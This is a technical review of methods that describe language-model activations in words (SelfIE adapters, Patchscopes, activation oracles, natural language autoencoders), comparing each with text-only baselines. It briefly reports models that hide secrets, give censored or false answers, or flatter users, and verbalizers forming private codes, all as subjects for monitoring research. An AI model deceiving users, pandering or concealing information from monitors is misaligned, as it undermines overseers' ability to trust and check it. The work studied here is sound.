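The adapter has one learned scale α and one learned bias vector b, 4,097 numbers in total for Llama-3.1-8B. Pepper and colleagues credit their results to "training a single bias vector" on the project's web page, and in the paper's abstract they attribute 85% of the improvement to it.

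That percentage refers to validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the wording of held-out labels. The loss was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with the scale alone, 1.79 with the scale and bias, and 1.62 with the best adapter. Adding the bias accounts for 2.76 of the 3.22 drop, or about 86%. But the bias is the same for every feature, and a model can predict labels better just by learning their usual style. When Pepper and colleagues set h to zero, leaving only the bias, an adapter produced the label "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", which it would then give to any feature.

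One experiment separated style from meaning by training an adapter on labels in capital letters. With the input vector scaled down so that the bias dominated, every label came out in capitals, but few described their features well. As the scale increased, accuracy rose and then fell, and the capitals disappeared.

The bias can't identify a feature without the vector, but it does help the model use the vector. Pepper and colleagues tested this by having a model write short conversations that fit a label and measuring the hit rate, which is the percentage of those conversations that activate the feature. Each method got six candidate labels per feature, and they rescored the best one on fresh text so that luck in the first scoring wouldn't inflate the result.

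| Method | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained SelfIE | 36.4 | 48.1 | 28.5 |
| Adapter with scale and bias | 59.2 | 66.8 | 38.9 |
| Original label, repeated | 50.8 | 50.0 | 32.6 |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 56.1 | 60.4 | 39.1 |

Untrained SelfIE also tries six scales, so the main difference between the first two rows is the bias, which adds 22.8 points on Llama 8B. Fine-tuning the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, reached 62.3, or 25.9 points above untrained SelfIE. The bias therefore achieves 88% of the gain from fine-tuning on this test, and anyone who fine-tunes an explainer should compare it with a bias adapter.

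The adapter's lead also depends on the baseline. The abstract reports that adapters score 70% on the 70B model, against 50% for their training labels. That result comes from a slightly larger adapter than the one in the table. Paraphrasing the original label and keeping the best version reaches 60.4%, which cuts the lead by about half. On Gemma, the paraphrases do as well as the adapter.

Larger adapters can act as lookup tables for their training labels. One with 16.8 million parameters reached a loss of 0.64 on its training labels but 1.74 on held-out labels, which was worse than the held-out loss of an adapter with a thirtieth as many parameters. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to memorization.

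They also tested whether an adapter could describe topics it had not been trained on. They recorded activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]", covering about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, and subtracted the average. An adapter trained on some of the topics then described the activations for others. Its description was closer to the correct topic than to any other for 93.7% of the held-out topics, compared with 1.3% for untrained SelfIE. Even the adapter with only one scale and one bias reached 79.4%. A nearest-neighbour lookup would score close to zero, because it can only return the labels of training topics.

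Beating a lookup doesn't show that the activation was needed, since the topic's name is in the prompt. The same problem affects a test that uses questions such as "Where was the author of *The Republic* born?" The adapter produced the unstated name, here Plato, at least once for 455 of 500 questions, while untrained SelfIE did so for 282. Pepper and colleagues kept only questions where the model could supply that name when asked directly, so a baseline that asked the model in plain text would have found all 500 names.

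## Models that read activations against models that read only the text

Asking a model in plain text is a useful check on Pepper and colleagues' adapter and on verbalizers in general. Text-only models have done about as well as verbalizers on ordinary factual questions. There is some evidence that verbalizers can read more than the text, but the effects are often small or come from a handful of examples.

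### How a verbalizer receives an activation

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) move an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, they might run the model on a sentence that mentions the United States and save the activation for "States" at some layer. They then run it on the prompt "The largest city in x", replace the activation for "x" with the saved one, and let it continue. If it writes "New York City", the saved activation was enough to produce that answer. The method needs no training when the same model is used for both runs. SelfIE, from the previous section, works in much the same way.

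In a test on 12 kinds of fact, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six of them than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. For the chief executives of companies, it scored 47.8%, against 5.0% for the probe. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried inserting the activation at every layer and counted Patchscopes as correct if any attempt worked, while the probe had one guess. They also kept only facts that the model could already complete from an ordinary prompt, so a text-only baseline given those prompts would have scored 100%. The filter makes sense for testing whether an activation carries a fact the model knows, but it means the test can't show an advantage over reading the text.

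*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the verbalizer to read activations. The target model is run on a user's message preceded by an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and GPT writes questions and answers about the instruction. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives the activations from the message and learns to answer the questions. LIT passes on the activations for every token at one layer, whereas Patchscopes usually passes on a single activation.

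Activation oracles are a broader version of LIT. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add each target activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after the oracle's second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives the two vectors equal weight, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer, or differences between activations, without being recalibrated. Its training set has about a million examples:

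- 64,000 questions about instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- 600,000 passages where the oracle has to predict the words just before or just after the activations it receives

Half of the passages in the last group ask for the earlier words. About 30% of the training examples therefore directly teach text inversion.

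### Six kinds of fact

Millicent Li and colleagues ran the fact-extraction test on which a Llama fine-tuned with LIT tied with a text-only Llama. They are a different group from the one that trained the explainers in the previous section. The full test covers six kinds of fact and also includes Patchscopes and a second model, Ministral 8B. Each model served as both target and verbalizer, and the scores are averaged over activations from the first 15 layers.

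| Fact | Llama, LIT | Llama, Patchscopes | Llama, text only | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, Patchscopes | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
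| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Because of the tie on Llama, the text-only baseline has a share of 1.00 there whatever the floor. On Ministral, its share is 1.11 with a floor of 0. These averages don't show some differences between tasks. On Llama, LIT was significantly better for athletes' positions and sports, and significantly worse for foods.

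The scoring favored the verbalizers. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. LIT had been trained to answer briefly, but an ordinary chat model can use 20 tokens before it gives its answer. Patchscopes got one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if any attempt succeeded. With a single source layer and a single target layer, its average on Llama fell from 0.38 to about 0.10. However, Patchscopes received only one token's activation, so its comparison with the text-only model was harder than LIT's.

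There is a simple reason to expect a tie on this kind of test. A model calculates each activation from the input text x and its own weights θ:

h = F(x; θ)

If the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, the text-only model has both the text x and the target's weights θ, so it will calculate the same activations when it reads the text. To show an advantage for reading activations, a test needs them to contain information that the text-only model lacks. The target could have learned facts that the verbalizer hasn't, the activations could carry context that the text-only model doesn't see, or a researcher could alter the activations directly.

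Using a different model as the verbalizer doesn't yet help much. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral with LIT to read Llama's activations, it averaged 0.08, even though it can recall most of these facts when prompted in text. Work on trained explainers similarly found that a model reads vectors much better when they resemble its own.

### Rebuilding the text first

Li and colleagues also tested whether text inversion could explain the verbalizers' scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama, without the activations.

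When the rebuilding model had the activations for all tokens, Llama's answers averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. A second Llama, fine-tuned on LIT's questions and answers but with text in place of activations, averaged 0.54, mainly because it did badly on questions about athletes' sports. When the rebuilding model had only one token's activation, the rebuilt text was much less accurate and the best average was 0.31. This was still most of the 0.38 that Patchscopes reached with many attempts, and about three times its score with one attempt.

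Text inversion is therefore enough to explain LIT's average score, although this doesn't prove that LIT works that way. When both methods were limited to layer 15, LIT did better on some facts. It scored 0.68 on athletes' positions and 0.83 on their sports, while ordinary Llama scored 0.58 and 0.76 from the rebuilt text. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that inversion always does better when both methods are limited to one layer.

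### Invented people

To give the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacked, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of and interviews with these people. They then ran the target on text that gave only a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about the other facts. Text inversion can recover the name but not the other facts, which appear nowhere in the text.

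In the first version of the dataset, a person's attributes fit the name, so a model can guess many of them from stereotypes. The second version shuffles the attributes between people. In the third, called PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and the attributes are made-up words. These are the average scores on Llama over the six attributes:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
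| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT was mostly guessing from the name rather than reading facts from the activations. It scores twice as high as the text-only model in the first row, but its score falls almost to zero in the second, where stereotypes no longer help. Its answers about the shuffled people also matched their original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. The text-only model could presumably have guessed about as well, but its answers tended to be long, which lowered its score under the 20-token limit.

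Patchscopes' score of 0.12 on the shuffled version comes almost entirely from sports, board games and music. These categories have few likely answers, and Li and colleagues suggest that with so many attempts, one will often be right by luck. If a method made 30 independent random guesses among 30 board games, at least one would be right 64% of the time (1 − (29/30)³⁰). Attempts from neighboring layers are far from independent, so the effect would be smaller, but a floor of 0 is still too low for this method.

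The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The verbalizers could have failed to use what the target had learned, they may be unable to produce made-up words they weren't trained on, or the activations for a bare name may not contain the facts. Li and colleagues tested the last possibility on a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten answers for each attribute. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on people it hadn't been trained on, compared with at least 0.10 for random guessing, so the activations contained some information about the facts, but apparently not much.

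They then fine-tuned the verbalizer on the same made-up facts, so that it had seen the words. LIT's average rose to 0.24 and Patchscopes' to 0.35. For comparison, they gave this verbalizer activations from the original Llama, which had not been trained on these facts, and the averages were 0.27 with LIT and 0.37 with Patchscopes. The original Llama is a null model here, and the verbalizer did no worse with its activations than with those of a model trained on the facts. The verbalizer probably recovered the name from the activations and supplied the rest from its own weights. Part of these scores also comes from guessing, because there were few possible answers.

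### Facts that are not in the text

To address this criticism, Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on a new version of the shuffled dataset, since the original wasn't public. The names in it gave no useful clue to the attributes. Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 500 texts about each of 100 people, ran them on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the oracle about one attribute at a time. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning, so they had never learned the facts.

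Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training set. Accuracy for a fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, was 35%, although oracles trained on less varied data did about as well. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge of the facts can produce the open models' gain.

Always giving the same answer would be a useful extra baseline. Often only three to five people share a given food or drink, so this baseline would score 3% to 5% on those attributes. It could score much more on an attribute such as sport if one value is common, and an oracle that had only learned to name common answers would then beat the untrained verbalizer. This matters less on a version of the test with only two possible answers, where the oracles again clearly outperformed the untrained verbalizer on all four models.

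The low scores may be due to the activations as well as the oracles. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of direct questions correctly when the questions resembled their training data, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge is brittle and perhaps not firmly represented in the activations. The oracles for Llama and Qwen outperformed the fine-tuned models on the yes-or-no questions. But to get the facts, asking the model an open question works far better than using an oracle. Oracles make more sense for models that won't answer, and Karvonen and colleagues also tested them on models trained to keep secrets.

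An oracle that beat the text-only model could still be reporting its own inferences rather than information encoded in the target model's activations. A summary of the work from Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers, gives the example of a target model whose activations encode various clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues and report "Irish" as if the activations already encoded that conclusion.

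### The same tokens in different contexts

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) presents the most critical tests of released activation oracles so far. The main target model was Qwen3 32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one set of 77 probes, about half of the oracle's responses were too vague to check, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations." Others were specific but wrong. For example, when Qwen was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that it was thinking about eggs laid by hens.

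To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a key fact. One version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other only its area. They took 54 fragments of Qwen's reasoning that didn't reveal whether anything was missing, such as "That means we only need to". The researchers then asked the oracle about the activations for each fragment, first in Qwen's reasoning about the complete problem and then inserted into its reasoning about the incomplete one.

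| Problem | Fragment | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

The first and third rows use identical tokens in different contexts. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. The second row is higher, but the words in that row differed.

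This is good evidence that the oracle relied on the immediate tokens. It is weaker evidence that the oracle overlooked information in the activations, because the activations for "That means we only need to" may not encode that a fact is missing. Training a probe to distinguish the two contexts using the same activations would help settle whether they do.

Two smaller tests had similar results. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle which number Qwen was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem. It repeatedly named 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. The other test compared 10 ordinary responses with 10 in which Qwen changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference and then justified the change without mentioning the user. Given Qwen's whole response, the oracle distinguished the two groups with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.60, where guessing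 gives 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

### Why a model changes course

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider with a word like "Wait". Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such cases from Qwen's work on arithmetic problems, choosing ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. They asked the oracle what information was missing, what Qwen was uncertain about and what alternatives it was considering. The oracle gave an answer that was both correct and specific in about 230 cases, or 10%. A language model could also answer correctly from the preceding text in all but about 100 of those, which left roughly 5% of the full set.

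So a text-only model could match more than half of the oracle's successes. This is not the text-only model's overall score, because the filter covers only turns where the oracle was right. On the other 2,070 turns, the text-only model may sometimes have succeeded where the oracle failed. The choice of turns has the opposite effect, since it had already excluded many cases that would have been easy from the text.

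In a direct comparison, a text-only model given only the few tokens whose activations went to the oracle got 0 of 181 right. Adding the user's original prompt raised this to 51. Neither version included the reasoning between the prompt and those tokens, though the oracle's activations could still carry information from it. A fair text-only baseline needs all the text the target had processed up to that point, because the target's attention layers can copy information forward from any earlier token.

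Jakkli and colleagues also edited Qwen's earlier reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, while keeping the tokens at the point of backtracking the same. The oracle correctly updated its answer in 8 of the 15 edited cases, kept the old answer in 5 and gave a wrong new one in 2. In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The oracle mentioned algebraic identities when the original reasoning used one, and described uncertainty about the other digits when the edited reasoning checked the last digit. But the phrase "units digit" came just before Qwen backtracked, and in all 8 successes the oracle repeated a keyword from nearby text. The activations did influence the oracle's answers, but possibly only by carrying those keywords.

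### Censored topics

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activations it is supposed to read. Qwen gives evasive or false answers about the Tiananmen Square killings, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, although Jakkli and colleagues had earlier shown that it has learned the facts. They tested whether an oracle could detect the censorship, using three checks on each topic.

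| Method | Tiananmen | Falun Gong | Uyghurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with activations | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| Oracle without activations | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 9 |
| Ordinary Qwen, text only | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |

Nine checks are too few to rank the methods, but they show no benefit from the activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen, so the censored facts are already in its weights, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to discuss them. The second row is an informative control that is easy to run, because it uses the same oracle and removes only the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the work, recommends this control as a standard check.

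### Where the oracles did better

Jakkli and colleagues found three tasks on which an oracle that read activations outperformed a model that read only text. In the first, the models chose among four possible reasons for a change of course. The oracle got 66% right and the text-only model got 47%, a difference of about three answers on only 15 questions. Guessing would get 25%, so the text-only model's gain over chance was 0.54 of the oracle's (the baseline share). The text-only model was also at a disadvantage because it saw little more than the word "Wait".

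The second task was to predict neighboring tokens in Qwen's reasoning. The oracle had F1 scores of 45% on previous tokens and 38% on next tokens, while a language model given the same short segment as text scored 19.5% and 29.8%. The large gap on previous tokens shows that activations contain information about earlier text and that the oracle can recover it. This is text inversion, though, and anyone with the full transcript could look up those tokens.

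The third result is better evidence that the oracle reads something beyond the text. The researchers steered Qwen by adding a vector for the concept of pirates to its activations, which neither the prompt nor the shared weights could reveal. At a low strength, 0.15, Qwen's reply to a question about its day looked normal, and a language model that read the reply detected no change, but the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". At a strength of 0.5, the reply turned into pirate talk.

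This result covers only one concept, and such demonstrations need a check for false positives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the word "book" appeared in 40% of one model's descriptions of targets unrelated to books. A fair test of the pirate result would count how often the oracle mentions the sea when nobody has steered the model, or has steered it toward something else.

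### Training against text inversion

Some of these failures may come from the training data. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that many of Pan and colleagues' questions are too hard to answer from activations, so training on them teaches an oracle to guess. They wrote new questions with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text.

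The oracle was also trained to predict text from the target's own reasoning rather than from web pages, read five neighboring layers at once instead of one, and received the activations at twice the previous strength.

They also built AObench, a set of 11 tasks meant to limit the benefit of text inversion. It includes Jakkli and colleagues' tests of missing information, hidden numbers and changes of course. One task presents identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Others measure how vague the oracle's answers are, or whether it gets the subject completely wrong, as in the hens example.

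On a scale where 0 means chance, the average AObench score rose from 0.244 with the original training to 0.435 with all four changes. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, and the target's own reasoning alone raised it to 0.274. The score for specific, checkable answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Hallucinations at first became a bigger problem, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Allowing for that, they report that the score for avoiding hallucinations improved from 68.8% to 84.6%.

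These scores show that the new oracle is better than the old one, but beating chance is much easier than beating a model that reads the text. An oracle that passes the test with identical tokens must be using the activations, but it may only be recovering the earlier text, which differs between the two contexts. Some tasks may also be unfair to oracles. A blog post on the project, *Building better activation oracles*, concedes that the missing information may be impossible to extract.

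Bauer and colleagues also think that Jakkli and colleagues underestimated the original oracles. Qwen's oracles tend to answer "No" to almost any yes-or-no question. On a test for answers that pander to the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83 when Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This bias toward "No" may not fully explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC. If they calculated it from the final yes-or-no answers, the bias would affect it too. Otherwise the difference must come from the examples or the model, and with only 20 examples, chance could have a large effect.

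Another difference is how many tokens' activations the oracle receives. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change course and scored the answers out of 5.

| Activations from | Score |
|---|---|
| Last token | 1.26 |
| Last 5 tokens | 1.54 |
| Last 20 tokens | 1.94 |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.10 |

With 20 tokens, the oracle roughly matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had read the full text, and with 50 it scored slightly higher. The text-only model's baseline share is therefore about 0.92 if the scale starts at 0, or 0.85 if it starts at 1. An oracle that relied on text inversion would also improve with more tokens, so the rising scores don't show whether this one did.

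*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles don't indicate how certain they are. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and trusting only answers that recur. This removes erratic guesses but not consistent mistakes, so an oracle that answered 10 to every arithmetic problem would still be trusted.

The oracle in these comparisons had special training for such questions, which the ordinary Qwen lacked. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model with the same training objective as the oracle, but gave it all the text up to the point where the activations were taken instead of the activations themselves. It performed similarly to the oracle. They ran the experiment only once and don't consider it strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, an oracle would be no more useful than the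 text-only model for monitoring a model, though it could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or help to audit a different model.

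## Natural language autoencoders: what reconstruction scores reward

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so researchers can train them only on properties they already know how to check. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, doesn't need known answers. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in text, a second model rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards how closely the result matches the original. The released NLAs rebuild activations well, but a description can score highly even if most of its checkable claims are false, and text written without access to the activation can score almost as well.

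### The round trip

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the two vectors, after scaling activations to length 1:

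L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, without seeing the activations, and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both halves of the autoencoder then train on these guesses, paired with the real activations. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from Claude. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose.

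The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from the mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

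### Anthropic's own checks

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also checked NLA claims about the input text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. In one case, the NLA was given a text about Korean historical records and named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

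Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading NLAs for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens. These checks cover only claims about the text, and there is no ground truth available for claims about what the model believes or plans.

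### Simpler ways to get the score

The simplest baseline gives the reconstructor a description of a different activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the cosine similarity between reconstructed and true activations after centering. Mismatched pairs averaged −0.001, so the baseline score is essentially 0. Dingeto also gave the reconstructor altered descriptions and the input text itself.

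| Text given to the reconstructor | Score |
|---|---|
| Verbalizer's description | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase of the description | 0.75 |
| Description with function words masked | 0.72 |
| Description with its words shuffled | 0.32 |
| The input text | 0.27 |
| Description with content words masked | 0.04 |

Another reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B used two more baselines, descriptions of random noise and descriptions swapped between texts. The correct descriptions beat both by a wide margin from layer 10 to layer 25, though the verbalizer was trained only on layer 20. NLA descriptions therefore do contain information about the specific activation they describe.

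In Dingeto's test, the input text has a baseline share of 0.32. Squaring the centered cosine gives roughly the variance explained, which is 0.71 for the description and 0.07 for the input text. Quoting the input seems much less effective than the description by either measure. However, the reconstructor was trained on descriptions, not raw text, which Dingeto thinks explains only part of the gap.

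A separate replication on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the warm start matters a great deal. The replication used Anthropic's code with a fifth of the documents and reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75. A follow-up replaced Claude's guesses in the warm start with the last 64 tokens of the text. It also tested a warm start in which Claude was told to write only false statements.

| Text given to the reconstructor | FVE |
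|---|---|
| The exact last 64 tokens, after a warm start on quotations | 0.81 |
| Descriptions from the standard NLA | 0.70 |
| Descriptions from the NLA started on false statements | 0.68 |
| Attempted quotations from the NLA started on quotations | 0.67 |
| Claude's guesses from the text, after the standard warm start | 0.61 |

The top row is the most trivial baseline because it only copies the end of the input, which requires no verbalizer. With a floor of 0, its baseline share is 1.16, compared with 0.87 for Claude's guesses, a text-only baseline. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* cites a similar experiment, in which a language model that never saw the activation wrote descriptions that worked about as well as the verbalizer's.

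A reconstructor that starts as a copy of the target model can nearly recompute an activation from the text that produced it, much like the text-only models in the previous section. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA cannot reproduce its whole input because the descriptions are shorter than the contexts. But on these figures, the last 64 tokens of the context are enough for a high score.

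The fourth row shows a different result, because its verbalizer was given only the activation and quoted the text badly. Its round-trip FVE was 0.19 after the warm start, against 0.35 for the standard version, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67. For a passage of paleo diet recipes, the verbalizer wrote a different passage about paleo diets that ended in the right token. The experiment's author describes it as quick and has little confidence in the exact figures.

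Much of the score seems to come from the description's final paragraph, which discusses the last token. Another forum post, *some observations about nla explanations*, found that removing this paragraph severely damaged reconstruction, while removing the other two had little effect. When the replicators trained an NLA with only the final paragraph, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

This probably helps explain the third row too. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly. By the end of training, a judge model rated 0.7% of that NLA's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version, although their FVE differed by only 0.02. Training also made the standard version less accurate, since 21% of its claims had been rated plausible after the warm start.

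### Gist, names and private codes

Dingeto tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by changing one claim at a time and measuring the drop in score. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A linear probe also recovered specific facts from single activations only about 6% of the time, against 18% for the general subject (both corrected for chance), so the verbalizer may often have no correct detail to report.

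*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports what looks like the opposite result on another model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Swapping all names, numbers and quotations in a description for others of the same type lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the themes lowered it by only 0.072. Yet a judge model rated about 90% of the specific claims as unsupported by the text.

The two findings are compatible, because changing every name at once does more damage than changing one, and a wrong name can still convey the right subject. In one example, the swap turned "Bing Maps" into "Stripe Payment", a clue to the reconstructor that the text was about payments instead of maps. The original names may also have served as clues to the kind of text.

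Dingeto also found private codes, but only in small artificial models trained on template stories. For a story about Mia in a forest with a compass, the verbalizer put her "at the market carrying a mirror", yet the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor relied on those false words. Most of that dependence disappeared when the reconstructor was trained separately. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. The released NLA's tolerance of paraphrase suggests that it relies on them less.

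### More informative and less accurate

The best evidence for NLAs is that their descriptions become more informative during training, although the training never rewards this directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found gains on five tests for three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on text classification for Opus 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that one NLA is better than another, but not that either beats a text-only baseline.

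Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured information and accuracy separately. One judge model answered questions using only the description, and another checked each claim in it against the source text. With Anthropic's four released NLAs, the first judge picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time (chance is 10%). The second judge found 76% to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted.

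A harder test used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Lek and colleagues asked who lent the book, then divided the probability of the right answer given the correct description by its probability given the other text's description. A description that mentions only the lending of a book would give a ratio of 1. In their own training runs on three open models, the typical ratio rose from between 2 and 3 after the warm start to between 3 and 11. So training added details specific to each text, although a higher ratio can also mean that the wrong description became more misleading.

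In the same runs, unsupported claims and writing faults generally increased with the FVE. The correlation between the FVE and an index of these faults was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. Anthropic, by contrast, reported a flat rate of false claims for its Claude NLAs. Both findings could be right, because the Claude models are more capable and the two groups used different judges.

Some evidence comes from interventions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit theme in the NLA's description with a mouse theme. They reconstructed activations from both descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They also changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd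 ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this shows a causal link between the state and the output. They object to calling the state a belief, since a representation of the instructions would respond to the same edit.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA trained on one model loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. Agents with access to an NLA also did better at an auditing task, a result examined in a later section.

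Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned trained NLA verbalizers into activation oracles and compared them with models that had first learned only to reproduce the tokens before an activation. The models with this simpler training were often about as good and took less compute to train, but some failed one test because they kept reproducing the earlier text instead of answering the question.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

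Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes two abilities. Identification means matching a description to the right activation, and discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false one. Denamganaï tested both on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using its reconstructor as the judge. The judge turns each candidate description c into a vector ĥ(c) and prefers the candidate with the highest score:

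score(c) = cos(ĥ(c), h)

This judge has advantages that a human reader lacks, because it compares candidates with the true activation and trained alongside the verbalizer.

For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï had the judge compare the verbalizer's description with descriptions of eight other activations. The judge chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model replace one, two or four claims with ones absent from the conversation, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The judge preferred the original in 60% of comparisons when one claim had changed (95% interval 47% to 73%), and in 56% to 64% across all three versions. Guessing would give 50%. When the changes were swaps of individual words not meant to change a claim, the judge performed at chance.

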